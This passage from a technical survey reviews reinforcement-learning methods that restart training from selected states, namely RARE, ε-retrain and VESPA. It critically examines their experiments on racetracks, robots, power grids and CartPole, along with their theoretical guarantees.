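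Ecoffet and colleagues also tested using a separate policy, instead of a reset, to return to a state. *Lucid Dreaming for Experience Replay* (2020), which restarts from randomly selected past states, points out that such a policy learns only how to return, not how to earn a high return in the task. Go-Explore also counts the agent as having arrived once it reaches any state in the target's group of similar states. This is good enough for exploration, but on a racetrack the agent could arrive in the right cell at the wrong speed.

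RARE could use the same technique in principle, but its evaluation stages would need much more computation. Each of the 111,438 runs for one stage on Maze would first have to reach the chosen state, which would take about 223,000 attempts in total if half of them failed. The published experiments loaded states directly.

### Results on Racetrack and MiniGrid

Gros and colleagues compared both versions of RARE with Go-Explore and with deep Q-learning, with and without prioritised replay. They measured performance from the original start states, so the results show whether training from other states helped with the original task. RARE did about as well as the other methods on River-deadend, and better than all of them on Maze and Hansen-bigger in both return and goal probability.

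The MiniGrid test had a door to open, moving obstacles and about 30 billion possible states. Neither form of deep Q-learning ever found the goal. Go-Explore did, which indicates that restarting in visited states was enough to find it. Both versions of RARE did clearly better than Go-Explore, but this could be due to the regret weighting or to any of the other differences between the methods.

For the racetrack with two start cells in a corner, the paper reports probabilities of reaching the goal of 0.50 for deep Q-learning, 0.65 for Go-Explore and 0.74 for RARE. RARE's agent still failed in about a quarter of its drives. The paper uses these numbers as an opening illustration and doesn't report how much they vary between training runs.

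The averages in the main comparison include only training runs in which the agent learned to reach the goal. Suppose one method succeeds in two of five runs, with a goal probability of 0.90 in both, and another succeeds in all five with 0.80. The published averages would be 0.90 and 0.80, but counting the failed runs as zero would reduce the first to 0.36. The paper doesn't report how many runs it excluded, so its averages measure how well successful agents perform without showing how likely training is to produce one.

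To test the regret estimate separately, the team designed the Maze-extended map. Narrow passages connect its bottom cells to the rest, so even the best policy often crashes on the way out. Go-Explore covered most of the map evenly but never found a way through the alley at the bottom. Without the regret estimate, RARE's replay version found a way through but trained on the alley more than was useful. With the estimate, it gave the alley less weight and still learned to get through.

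Adding the regret estimate to the version that changes where episodes begin significantly raised both the return and the goal probability. This is good evidence that the estimate can prevent wasted practice. But the team designed the map to include a region where even the best possible performance is low, and did not repeat the comparison on the three ordinary maps. The ablation also doesn't test a region that the agent can solve only after long training, where the estimate should do harm.

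### RARE with continuous states and actions

Scherer (2025), in *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces*, tested RARE on two simulated robots in Safety Gymnasium, a set of benchmark tasks with hazards. The thesis combines RARE with PPO and with soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that learns from a replay buffer and rewards the policy for varying its actions. The Point robot has separate controls for driving and turning. The Car robot steers by driving its two front wheels at different speeds and is harder to control. Every ordinary episode began in the same place, and any safety violation ended it.

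Safety Gymnasium had no function for loading a saved state, so Scherer had to change its code. Restoring a situation required the robot's joint positions and velocities, the state of its motors, the position of every object and the random seed.

In the Circle task, a robot drives around a circle that is partly blocked by walls. Scherer trained each method with five random seeds. For Car with two walls, adding RARE to PPO slightly lowered the average probability of surviving an episode but reduced its standard deviation between runs from 0.22 to 0.06. This might mean more reliable training, but a single bad run could also account for the difference, since four perfect runs and one with a survival probability of 0.5 would have a standard deviation of 0.22. With SAC, both versions of RARE raised Car's average survival probability with both two and four walls.

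The results for Point with four walls were the reverse. SAC without RARE survived almost every episode, and both versions of RARE did considerably worse. RARE also made PPO worse. When Scherer added a crash penalty of 2.5 to the reward, the ordinary methods improved and RARE's advantage mostly shrank or disappeared. Changing the start states may therefore have helped most where the reward didn't directly penalize crashes.

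Each method had only one training run on the Goal task, in which a robot drives to a series of targets among obstacles. In the hardest version for the Car robot, which gave a reward of 5 for each target and none for getting closer, RARE raised PPO's average return from 1.30 to 5.58, but the survival probability fell from 0.85 to 0.36. The agent trained without RARE reached very few targets and probably survived by hardly moving.

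Some of the mixed results may be due to how Scherer adapted the method. The archive sorted states by position alone, although the obstacles in the Goal task move between episodes. A high value from an easy layout could become the best known value for a much harder layout at the same position, and the estimated regret there would stay high whatever the agent did. The evaluation stages also measured return instead of survival, so the extra practice did not directly target safety.

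For the final comparison, Scherer chose the saved network with the highest reward during training. Training reward is a poor criterion for RARE because it depends on how difficult the current start states are. RARE's evaluation stages already measure performance from the original starts and would have been a better basis for the choice.

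## Restarting around violations seen during training

RARE has to pause training and run many simulations to find out where the policy fails. ε-retrain, the method of Marzari and colleagues, has no evaluation stages and instead uses the safety violations that occur during ordinary training, which already show where the policy is weak. Whenever the agent breaks a safety rule, the program draws a small box around the state just before the violation, and later episodes can begin inside that box.

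### From a violation to a retrain area

The environment has to report each violation with a *cost* signal. The rest of the procedure is simple:

1. When the agent commits a violation, take the state from one step earlier.
2. Replace each number in that state with an interval of width ω. The resulting box is a *retrain area*.
3. If the store already holds a similar area, merge the two. Otherwise add the new one.
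4. Begin the next episode in a randomly chosen retrain area with probability ε, and in the original start distribution otherwise.
5. Lower ε as training goes on.

Marzari's team give the example of a robot that has just driven into an obstacle. Its state consists of five distance readings, x₀ to x₄, and the distance and heading of its target, x₅ and x₆. With ω = 0.05, the retrain area is

x₀, x₄, x₅, x₆ in [0.95, 1];  x₁, x₃ in [0.03, 0.08];  x₂ in (0, 0.05]

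The forward sensor gives x₂, and a low reading means an obstacle is close. The robot therefore has an obstacle right in front of it and free space on both sides. Starting an episode here gives it another chance to turn away.

The boxes come from CROP, an earlier method in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023), which used them to compute a reward penalty. CROP drew 10,000 random points from a box, passed them through the policy network, and counted how often the network would repeat the action that had caused the collision. The higher this share, the larger the penalty. Points that described impossible situations hardly mattered in CROP, which only passed them through the network, but they matter in ε-retrain because the simulator has to load them.

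The probability ε of starting an episode in a retrain area falls linearly from 1. The team describes it as falling to 0, but the settings it lists as best have a minimum of 0.5, reached after three quarters of the training. On this schedule, about 69 percent of all episodes begin in retrain areas (once there are any). Half still do at the end, so the training objective never returns to the original one.

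Each area is meant to have the same chance of selection, so a corner where the robot crashed a hundred times gets no more starts than one where it crashed once. The program does not measure how likely a violation is from each area. A single chance violation is enough to create an area, and the published algorithm has no step that removes it once the agent has learned to act safely there. In the experiments, the store held up to 500 areas.

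### Merging two areas

To decide whether two areas are similar, the program compares their intervals feature by feature. The distance between the intervals [a, b] and [a′, b′] is

d = max(|a − a′|, |b − b′|)

and the areas count as similar if this distance is at most β for every feature. Each merged interval then runs from the smaller lower end to the larger upper end. Suppose that the robot has a second, nearly identical collision, and that β is 0.03, as in the experiments.

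| Feature | First area | Second area | Distance | Merged area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | [0.95, 1.00] | [0.93, 0.98] | 0.02 | [0.93, 1.00] |
| x₁ | [0.03, 0.08] | [0.05, 0.10] | 0.02 | [0.03, 0.10] |
| x₂ | (0, 0.05] | [0.01, 0.06] | 0.01 | (0, 0.06] |
| x₃ | [0.03, 0.08] | [0.02, 0.07] | 0.01 | [0.02, 0.08] |
| x₄ | [0.95, 1.00] | [0.95, 1.00] | 0 | [0.95, 1.00] |
| x₅ | [0.95, 1.00] | [0.94, 0.99] | 0.01 | [0.94, 1.00] |
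| x₆ | [0.95, 1.00] | [0.92, 0.97] | 0.03 | [0.92, 1.00] |

No distance exceeds 0.03, so the program merges the areas. If the target's heading, x₆, had differed by 0.04, the program would have kept both areas, although the target had nothing to do with the collision. CROP was less strict here, because it counted a difference in a feature only if at least one of the two intervals lay in a range that indicated danger.

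The merged box has 5.4 times the volume of either original, and nearly two thirds of it lies in neither. The effect grows quickly with the number of features. In the experiments' navigation task, which has 22 features and an ω of 0.025, widening every interval by 0.01 multiplies the volume by about 1,600. Most of a merged area can therefore consist of feature combinations that the agent has never encountered.

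The boxes can't grow forever, though. A new area always has width ω and has to match the stored one to within β at both ends, so no interval can become wider than ω + β. In the example the limit is 0.08, and x₆ has already reached it.

### When a nearby state is impossible or useless

Like the boxes in reachability analysis, a retrain area leaves out the links between features. In a room with fixed obstacles, five numbers determine everything the navigation robot observes: the coordinates of its position, the direction it faces, and the coordinates of the target. Drawing 22 values independently will almost always produce a set of readings that the robot could not observe anywhere in the room. The simulator also needs a position for the robot, not a list of sensor readings. Marzari and colleagues write only that the environment resets to a configuration similar to the one before the violation,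 without explaining how they get from the box to that configuration.

Robot arms have the same problem even when the features describe the simulator's state directly. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* that a tiny change in the joint angles of a seven-joint arm can move its hand a long way, possibly into a solid object. They therefore add noise to the actions instead of the state. The program loads a state known to be valid, lets the robot make a few random movements, and uses the states it passes through as new starts. All of these states are possible because the simulator produced them. This requires some extra simulation, and from a state just before a crash, some of the random movements will presumably end in the crash.

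An invalid state can also break the simulator. *Coping With Simulators That Don't Always Return* (2020) describes an experiment with WormSim, a simulator of roundworm movement whose state consists of 510 numbers. The researchers added random noise to the 98 numbers that describe the worm's body position. Larger noise made failures much more common, because the program could not solve its equations of motion from badly distorted positions. In one setting, about 75 percent of the noisy states were unusable. A neural network that learned to propose better noise reduced this only to about 53 percent.

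The box may also include possible states that are poor places to practise, because the agent is in no danger or a violation is already unavoidable. Going back one step makes an unavoidable violation more likely than going back five, as Müller's crash rule did. This matters less in the navigation task, where a collision doesn't end the episode, so the robot can still learn to get away from the wall.

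Florensa's team filter out both kinds of useless start by keeping only states from which the agent reaches the goal sometimes but not always. They estimate this from ordinary training episodes, so they need no extra simulations. ε-retrain has no such filter. Another approach is to start only from recorded states. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) takes its candidates from demonstrations of the task and favours those from which the agent's episodes end soon. It also assumes that neighbouring states are about equally dangerous, but only to decide which recorded states to try more often. If the assumption is wrong, the agent wastes some practice but never starts in an impossible state.

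Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that the states near a violation are not always dangerous, particularly in highly non-linear systems such as power grids. For these systems they set ω to 0, so that the agent restarts from the exact state before the violation. This also keeps the state physically consistent, because power flows through a network obey fixed equations and one flow can't change without others changing too.

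But setting ω to 0 may not be enough. The team lists the same merging threshold, β = 0.03, for all tasks. If two exact states have values of 0.40 and 0.42 for one feature and are also close on the others, the merging rule combines them into an area with the interval [0.40, 0.42]. The program would then draw intermediate states that never occurred. To prevent this, the program would have to either set β to 0 on the power grid as well, or keep the original states and draw only from those.

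### What the improvement bound guarantees

The team supports ε-retrain with a proof about policy updates. It builds on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, developed from the work of Kakade and Langford. The difficulty in any update is that the performance of a new policy π′ depends on the states it will visit, while the available data come from the old policy π. Schulman's team therefore use an estimate L(π′), which assumes that the agent will keep visiting the same states as before. They prove that the true performance J(π′) satisfies

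J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − C · D,  with C = 4kγ / (1 − γ)²

Here k is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. D measures how much the two policies differ in the state where they differ most, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the estimate L exceeds the old policy's performance by more than the penalty C · D, the new policy must perform better than the old one.

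Marzari and colleagues show that the same kind of bound holds when a share ε of the episodes begins in retrain areas. The constant k becomes

k(1 − ε) + k′ε

where k′ is the largest advantage on paths that begin in those areas. As k′ can't exceed the maximum over all states, the bound is never worse than the original. If k is 10, k′ is 6 and ε is 0.5, the value falls to 8 and the penalty shrinks by a fifth. The team cites this as a reason for the method's good results, but it is doubtful that k′ is usually much smaller. Just before a crash, the choice between braking and driving on can matter more than almost anywhere else, so the largest advantages may well lie in the retrain areas.

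In the final statement of the result, Marzari and colleagues mistakenly give the denominator of Schulman's constant as 1 − γ² instead of (1 − γ)², and their 2025 conference version repeats the error. At a discount factor of 0.99, the correct constant is 39,600k and the printed one is 199k. The lemma behind the result has the correct denominator, so this is probably a misprint. The same derivation defines an intermediate quantity as a KL divergence, whereas the original theorem uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities.

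The size of the constant determines whether the guarantee is useful in practice. At the experiments' target KL divergence of 0.01 per update, the correct penalty is at least 396k. The estimated gain from an update cannot exceed k/(1 − γ), or 100k, so the bound guarantees nothing for updates of this size. With the misprinted constant, the penalty would be only about 2k, and the guarantee would seem achievable. Schulman and colleagues note that the theoretical penalty would require very small steps, which is why TRPO limits the average divergence instead. Marzari's team concede in a footnote that the theory does not hold for most practical deep learning algorithms.

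An update small enough to satisfy the bound may not improve performance from the original starts, because the guarantee concerns the mixed objective. Suppose ε is 0.5 and an update raises the success rate for episodes that start in the retrain areas from 0.40 to 0.60, but lowers it for episodes that start from the original starts from 0.90 to 0.85. The mixed objective rises from 0.65 to 0.725, as the bound permits, but the agent has become worse at its actual task. The mixture also changes as ε falls and new retrain areas are added, so successive updates don't improve the same objective. The bound also concerns reward, not the number of violations. The team has since extended the theory to value-based methods, such as deep Q-learning, and found that the restarts preserve their convergence properties.

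### Four tasks and 1,600 training runs

Marzari and colleagues tested ε-retrain on four simulated tasks. Two are the running tasks mentioned earlier, Hopper and HalfCheetah, in which the reward grows with speed. Hopper is a one-legged robot with a speed limit of 0.74 metres per second, and HalfCheetah is a two-legged one with a limit of 3.21. In the power-grid task, the agent controls generators to supply three consumers without breaking the grid's operating limits. In the navigation task, a wheeled robot drives to random targets without a map and should avoid collisions. All agents, with or without restarts, received a small penalty for each violation.

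The team added the restarts to PPO, TRPO and a *Lagrangian* version of each. A Lagrangian method sets a limit on the violations per episode, raises the penalty while the agent exceeds the limit, and lowers it when the agent complies. The team ran all four algorithms with and without restarts on four tasks, using 50 random seeds for each combination, for a total of 1,600 training runs. This is a strength of the study, because an average over 50 runs has about a third of the random error of an average over five, and the team did not select only the best runs.

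In Hopper and HalfCheetah, PPO and TRPO agents trained with restarts sped less but earned a substantially lower return. The Lagrangian results suggest that restarts may reduce return more than the speed limit requires. By the end of training, all Lagrangian agents kept within their limit of 25 violations per episode, but those without restarts still earned more, possibly because they came closer to that limit. The team's explanation is that the agents without restarts committed more violations during training, which led them to explore more and learn to run better.

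The restarts made both PPO and TRPO safer on the power grid. On the navigation task, they improved PPO's return and reduced its collisions. They also improved TRPO's return, but its number of collisions was about the same with or without them.

For the Lagrangian methods, the team also reports the share of training steps during which the agent violated its constraint:

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Power grid | Navigation |
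|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian PPO | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| with ε-retrain | 0.04 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| with ε-retrain | 0.25 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Restarts nearly eliminated violations for three of the four running agents but increased them by more than a third on the power grid. Marzari's team attribute the increase to repeatedly starting in an unstable grid. They report that these agents still ended up managing the grid better than the Lagrangian agents without restarts. A robot that is running too fast can perhaps slow down within a few steps, while a grid may stay unstable for much of the episode. Shorter episodes may also have contributed to the low violation counts in Hopper, where the episode ends when the robot falls. A robot that falls early has little time to collect 25 violations.

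These figures come from training, when at least half of the restarted agents' episodes begin in retrain areas. The return and cost curves also come from training, and the team does not describe a separate test from the original starts. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of a different policy with the effect of different starts. On the power grid, this could make the restarted agents look less safe than they would be in normal use.

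It is also unclear how much it matters that the restarts are from violations. The main comparison is with ordinary starts. It does not include restarts from randomly chosen states that the agent has visited, which in Müller's experiments often did about as well as restarts from states before a crash. The closest test uses *vine*, a variant of TRPO that returns to states on the agent's recent paths and tries several actions from each. Marzari's team found that vine performed about as well as ordinary TRPO but needed more data. But vine uses its restarts to compare actions more precisely, not to give the agent full episodes from new places, so this result doesn't show whether restarting from violations is better than restarting from other visited states.

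Two of the same researchers and a new colleague returned to power grids in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations* (Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, 2025). They trained agents on a grid with six substations, again with 50 runs per method, and counted a violation when the load on a transmission line exceeded 95 percent of its capacity. With restarts, PPO and TRPO were safer, learned faster and had higher returns, and the Lagrangian versions reached a better balance of return and violations. The study doesn't report how often the Lagrangian agents exceeded their limits during training, so it is unclear whether the increase on the earlier grid would recur.

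### Verifying the finished policies

Marzari and colleagues used formal verification only after training, to measure the finished navigation policies, and not to choose start states in ε-retrain. They picked three retrain areas and applied input-output verification to each, using the area as the input region, to compute the share of it in which a policy would choose a speed high enough to cause a collision. The table gives this share as a percentage, averaged over all training runs.

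| Method | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.59 |
| PPO with ε-retrain | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.22 |
| TRPO | 0.015 | 0.69 | 0.8 |
| TRPO with ε-retrain | 0.014 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 0.013 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Lagrangian PPO with ε-retrain | 0.006 | 0 | 0.012 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 0.00005 | 0.012 | 0.58 |
| Lagrangian TRPO with ε-retrain | 0.0004 | 0.007 | 0.46 |

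The agents with restarts did better in ten of the twelve comparisons. The exceptions are TRPO in area 3, where the share was 1 percent with restarts and 0.8 percent without, and Lagrangian TRPO in area 1, where it was eight times as high with restarts but still tiny. The advantage is most consistent for the two forms of PPO. For ordinary TRPO, the differences in the other two areas are so small that they could easily be due to chance, and the team gives no measure of the spread between runs.

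The test also favours ε-retrain, because all three areas came from the training of agents that used it. Those agents could practise in these areas or very similar ones, while the other agents had no special practice there. A fairer test would use areas around the ordinary agents' collisions or from a different room. The figures are shares of volume, although Marzari's team describe them as probabilities of a collision.

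Even the ordinary agents chose an acceptable speed in more than 99 percent of every area. By this measure, the areas were almost harmless by the end of training, yet with a minimum ε of 0.5, half of the episodes would still have started in such areas. Lowering ε further, or dropping areas the agent had mastered, would have let those episodes start in other states.

The team also transferred navigation policies from the simulator to a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. It used the verification results to select the safest agent trained with TRPO alone and the safest trained with TRPO and restarts. It then tested both in several difficult situations, some with part of the distance sensor covered. The team does not report the number of trials or collisions. In the cases it shows, the agent trained without restarts drove straight towards the target and hit an obstacle, while the other took a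 longer, safer route.

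## Restarting from regions found by a formal verifier

ε-retrain returns only to violations that the agent has already committed, so it cannot help with failures too rare to occur during training. VESPA, the method of König and colleagues, instead starts episodes in the counterexample regions that a formal verifier finds, and these can include such rare failures.

### One round of VESPA

The policy is a decision tree of depth 7, so it has at most 128 leaves, each with its own action. König's team first train the tree with PPO in the ordinary way. Each round after that has four steps:

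1. Verify the tree by reachability analysis, with boxes or zonotopes split along its thresholds. The verifier also records the actions that led to each piece. It stops at the first step where a piece extends into the unsafe states, or at step 200.
2. Walk back from the violation. The program takes the unsafe part of each such piece and undoes its recorded actions, the latest first, for a fixed number of steps called the *lookback*. The result is a counterexample region.
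3. Fine-tune the tree with PPO for 100,000 simulated steps. Half of the episodes begin in a counterexample region and the rest in the original start distribution.
4. Verify the new tree. If it does worse than the old one, discard it and fine-tune the old tree again with a different random seed.

On CartPole, a tree's score in the last step is the number of time steps before its first violation, and the new tree replaces the old one if its score is at least as high. Because the verifier stops at the first violation, each round works only on the earliest failure, and later failures aren't found until that one is fixed.

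On MountainCarContinuous, the car has to reach the top of a hill within 200 steps. The team divides the start positions into 16,384 narrow intervals and verifies each one separately. The verifier drops every piece that lies entirely in the goal, and any piece left after step 200 counts as a failure. A new tree has to succeed from a larger share of these intervals than the old one, or from all of them.

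Episodes that begin partway through the 200 steps run only for the remaining steps. For example, an episode that starts from a counterexample region at step 55 lasts at most 145 steps.

### Why training cannot begin at the violation

When a violation occurs on CartPole, the pole has already tilted too far or the cart has left its track. An episode that began there would end at once and teach the agent nothing. Going back a single step often doesn't help either. Suppose a car is 10 metres from an obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². From speed v, it needs

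v² / (2 · 5)

metres to stop, which is 14.4 metres at 12 m/s. The car has not hit anything yet, but it will do so about 1.1 seconds later even with the brakes fully on. From 15 metres at the same speed, the driver can still stop with 60 centimetres to spare. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use the same formula to mark the limit of safe driving in a cruise-control task.

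Suppose the driver never braked, and a simulator can restore the car to where it was at any tenth of a second before the crash. The table shows the result of full braking from each point.

| Steps back from the crash | Distance left at 12 m/s | Result of full braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 m | Crash |
| 10 | 12.0 m | Crash |
| 13 | 15.6 m | Stops 1.2 m short |
| 25 | 30.0 m | Stops 15.6 m short |

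At 6 m/s the car needs only 3.6 metres to stop, so seven steps are enough. Going back t seconds at constant speed v gains vt metres, which covers the stopping distance if t is at least half the time the car takes to stop. The right lookback therefore depends on speed, so any fixed number of steps is a compromise.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) makes an assumption that limits how far back from a violation one must go to find a recoverable state. The paper calls a state *irrecoverable* if it is not yet a violation but every possible sequence of actions leads to one. It assumes that the violation then comes within H steps, whatever the agent does. The state H + 1 steps before a first violation must therefore have been recoverable, because otherwise the violation would have happened sooner. If a car needs 24 steps to stop from its top speed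 of 12 m/s, H is 24, and the state 25 steps before a first violation is always recoverable, however the driver behaved.

Going back too far also causes problems. From 30 metres, much of the episode is ordinary driving, and a slightly changed policy may reach the obstacle at a different speed and never face the situation that caused the crash. The verifier's boxes can also become less accurate with every action it undoes. With the longest possible lookback, the agent starts from the original start set again.

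### Failure under one policy and failure under every policy

Whether a state is irrecoverable depends on the environment, not the agent. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) calls a state *viable* if at least one policy stays safe from it forever, and *irrecoverable* if it is currently safe but not viable. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls a state *k-irrecoverable* if a violation is certain within k steps under any control. With steps of a tenth of a second, the car at 12 m/s with 10 metres left is 11-irrecoverable.

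A verifier that follows a single policy answers a different question. Imagine a driver who always brakes when 10 metres remain. At 12 m/s, this driver crashes from a start at 10 metres, at 15 metres and at 40 metres. Any driver would crash from 10 metres, but a better one would stop in time from 15 or 40. If F(π) is the set of states from which policy π fails, and L is the set from which every policy fails, then L is always part of F(π), and the states worth practising are

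F(π) \ L

that is, the states in F(π) but not in L. In a task without randomness where each episode either succeeds or fails, these are exactly the states where the regret is 1. In L the regret is 0, because even the best policy fails.

VESPA doesn't test whether a state belongs to L and relies on the lookback to reach a state outside it. If the start state is still in L, the agent learns little from the episode. During fine-tuning on CartPole, the agent gets 1 point for each step it survives and −100 when it fails. From a state in L, every choice leads to the −100, and the choices differ only by the few points earned before the fall, so the agent can learn at most to delay the fall.

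Kresse and colleagues call L the *losing set* and note that computing it exactly can be intractable, and that no algorithm can do so for sufficiently general systems. In the cruise-control task, L is known exactly, so they could place start states just on the safe side of its boundary. One of their baselines used PPO fine-tuning with 10 percent of episodes starting there, in five runs of 200,000 steps each. At every saved checkpoint, some tests that started near the boundary still ended in a collision. The special starts may still have helped, since this baseline also changed the reward and the team didn't try it without them. But the collisions show that recoverable, well-placed start states are not enough to guarantee safety.

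### Choosing the lookback

For CartPole, König and colleagues chose a lookback of 10 steps, or a fifth of a second in the standard simulator. They had tried 2, 6, 10 and 14 in a random search over 25 combinations of settings, using eight trees excluded from the final evaluation. They don't report how the other values performed, so it is unclear how much the choice matters.

For MountainCarContinuous, they set the lookback to the full 200 steps without searching for a value. A car that reaches the hilltop late may have lost time at any point, and they argue that its first few swings matter most. Whether a pole falls, by contrast, depends mainly on the last few moments.

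Two robotics studies that find failures by simulation give more evidence on how far to go back. *SEA-Nav* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses PPO to train a four-legged robot to cross cluttered rooms. When a collision ends an episode, the simulator has an 80 percent chance of returning the robot to its exact position and velocity about two seconds earlier. The robot can travel up to 3.4 metres in that time at its maximum permitted speed of 1.7 m/s, so it has room to choose another route as well as to brake. In the hardest rooms, the robot reached the goal in 90 percent of tests when trained with these restarts and 83 percent when trained without them. It collided in 5 and 8 percent of tests, respectively. In easy rooms both versions always succeeded. The tests started from random points rather than states before a crash, so they measure performance at the actual task. The reported spread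 is between repeated tests, though, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if the robot were trained again.

*ESCAPE* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several lookbacks on a robot arm that reaches into shelves and boxes. It uses imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning. After a collision, the program moves the arm back, a planner computes a safe path from there, and the network learns to copy that path. The table gives the percentage of tasks the arm completed without a collision.

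| Start of the corrected path | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps back | 91.9 | 72.9 | 82.9 |
| 20 steps back | 89.1 | 72.4 | 81.2 |
| Beginning of the episode | 92.7 | 67.9 | 81.0 |
| Random mix of these | 90.3 | 76.2 | 83.7 |

The arm completed 63.8 percent of the hard tasks before this training, and every choice of starting point improved on that. Starting from the beginning was best for easy tasks and worst for hard ones. The mix did best overall, but its lead over 15 steps was only 7 of 937 tasks. A mix is still a sensible default if the best distance varies between violations, as it does for the braking car.

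A program can also work out how far back to go for each violation separately. ReachECO, the repair method of Kresse and colleagues, first goes back to the last decision before the violation and looks for another action that avoids it. If there is none, it goes back one more step and searches for a safe continuation of two steps, and so on. For a simulated car that has to steer around two obstacles, it ran 1,358 searches one step deep, 88 two steps deep and 7 three steps deep. In the cruise-control task with a large start set, it needed searches at least 11 steps deep unless it had information about the losing set. ReachECO uses the result to change individual actions, not to choose start states, but VESPA could use the same search to set its lookback. The drawback is the amount of computation, because the number of action sequences can grow exponentially with depth.

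### CartPole with and without counterexample starts

König's team compared VESPA with a control that uses the same loop, verifier, acceptance rule and random seeds but draws every episode's start state from the original distribution. Each method fine-tuned 24 trees twice, giving 48 pairs of runs of up to 11 rounds each. In the table, a pair counts for a method only if the verifier showed that its tree was safe for longer than the other method's.

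| Round | Verified steps, VESPA | Verified steps, control | Runs out of memory, VESPA | Runs out of memory, control | Pairs with VESPA ahead | Pairs with control ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 79.0 | 70.7 | 17 | 10 | 18 | 6 |
| 2 | 85.1 | 74.5 | 26 | 14 | 24 | 7 |
| 3 | 86.2 | 76.9 | 30 | 15 | 26 | 5 |
| 5 | 90.4 | 79.8 | 37 | 16 | 23 | 3 |
| 11 | 92.7 | 85.2 | 40 | 26 | 14 | 2 |

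VESPA reached an average of 85.1 verified steps after two rounds, and the control needed ten rounds to get as far. After three rounds, VESPA was ahead in 26 pairs and behind in 5. If all the pairs were independent, chance would produce a split this uneven only about one time in 5,000. But the 24 trees come from 12 training runs, and each run supplied a full tree and a pruned copy that behaves the same way. The evidence is therefore weaker than the same number of independent pairs would provide, though it still favours the counterexample starts.

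The later rounds are harder to interpret because the verifier can run out of memory. When it does, the run usually ends, and the number of steps verified so far counts as a lower bound. By the last round, the verifier had run out of memory in 40 VESPA runs and 26 control runs. Two lower bounds can't be ranked, so VESPA's lead in the paired comparisons shrinks to 14 against 2, with 32 pairs equal or undecided. The final averages are at least 92.7 steps for VESPA and at least 85.2 for the control, and the true difference could be larger or smaller than 7.5 steps. The control runs also tended to last longer, so they had more training by the end.

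The number of verified steps is an incomplete measure of safety. Suppose one tree fails at step 60 from one start in ten million, and another fails at step 90 from a fifth of all starts. The first scores 59 and the second 89, so the acceptance rule would rank the second higher, although almost anyone would rather use the first.

This may be more than a theoretical concern, because the trees with the longest proofs, those trained with VESPA, were on average the least reliable on the standard task. The average return fell from 496 for the original trees to 423 with VESPA and 477 with the control. Failure can lower a CartPole episode's return by at most 500 points, so at least about 15 percent of the test episodes with VESPA ended in failure before step 500, compared with at least about 5 percent for the control and 1 percent for the original trees.

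The team attributes the drop in return to fine-tuning on only 200 steps, while the return counts 500. A tree could learn to let the cart drift slowly, which is harmless for 200 steps but takes it off the track later. This is plausible, but the control had the same 200-step limit and lost only 19 points, while VESPA lost 73. VESPA's episodes were even shorter because half of them began partway through, and the agent may have forgotten some of what it knew about ordinary starts. The median return with VESPA was 492, so a minority of badly damaged trees accounts for most of the drop. An acceptance rule that also required a minimum return would have rejected those trees with almost no drawback.

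### How the control improved without counterexamples

The control gained 21.4 verified steps, nearly three quarters of VESPA's 28.9, without starting any episodes in a counterexample region. Part of this gain probably comes from the acceptance rule, because any method that produces varied candidates and keeps the ones with the longest proofs will make some progress. If fine-tuning taught the tree nothing and just moved its score up or down by 15 steps with equal probability, the loop would keep the improvements and discard the rest, so the average score would rise by 7.5 steps in one round. The control's actual gain in the first round was 6.9 steps.

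The reward changed as well. Ordinary CartPole penalizes failure only through the loss of future points, but during fine-tuning both methods received −100 at the first unsafe state. Extra training is a less likely explanation for the control's progress, because 11 rounds add only 1.1 million steps to each tree's original 50 million. The study doesn't include a version that accepts every new tree, or one without the penalty, so it can't separate these effects. It does isolate the effect of the start states, which were the only difference between the two methods. The full rise from 63.8 to 92.7 overstates what VESPA's counterexamples contribute, because the rest of the loop also produces improvements.

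The study also doesn't show whether a verifier is the best source of restart states. Its control used only ordinary starts, so it didn't test restarts from states picked at random from the middle of earlier episodes. In many of Müller's racetrack experiments, such states worked about as well as states before a crash. Ordinary CartPole episodes begin with the pole almost upright and the cart almost still, so VESPA's agents got more practice with a tilted pole and a moving cart than the control did. Random restarts might have provided some of the same benefit.

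### MountainCarContinuous as a reweighting problem

In 53 of 60 runs on MountainCarContinuous, VESPA produced trees that the verifier could prove successful from every permitted start, compared with 46 runs for the control. König and colleagues note that comparable proofs in earlier work covered only 15 to 30 percent of the start positions. The average return rose from 84 to 92 with both methods, so obtaining the proofs did not require sacrificing performance.

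| Round | Complete proofs, VESPA | Complete proofs, control | Start intervals proved, VESPA | Start intervals proved, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 55.7% | 55.7% |
| 1 | 20 | 13 | 87.2% | 85.9% |
| 2 | 36 | 23 | 94.5% | 92.8% |
| 3 | 45 | 32 | 98.0% | 96.5% |
| 5 | 53 | 46 | 99.6% | 99.2% |

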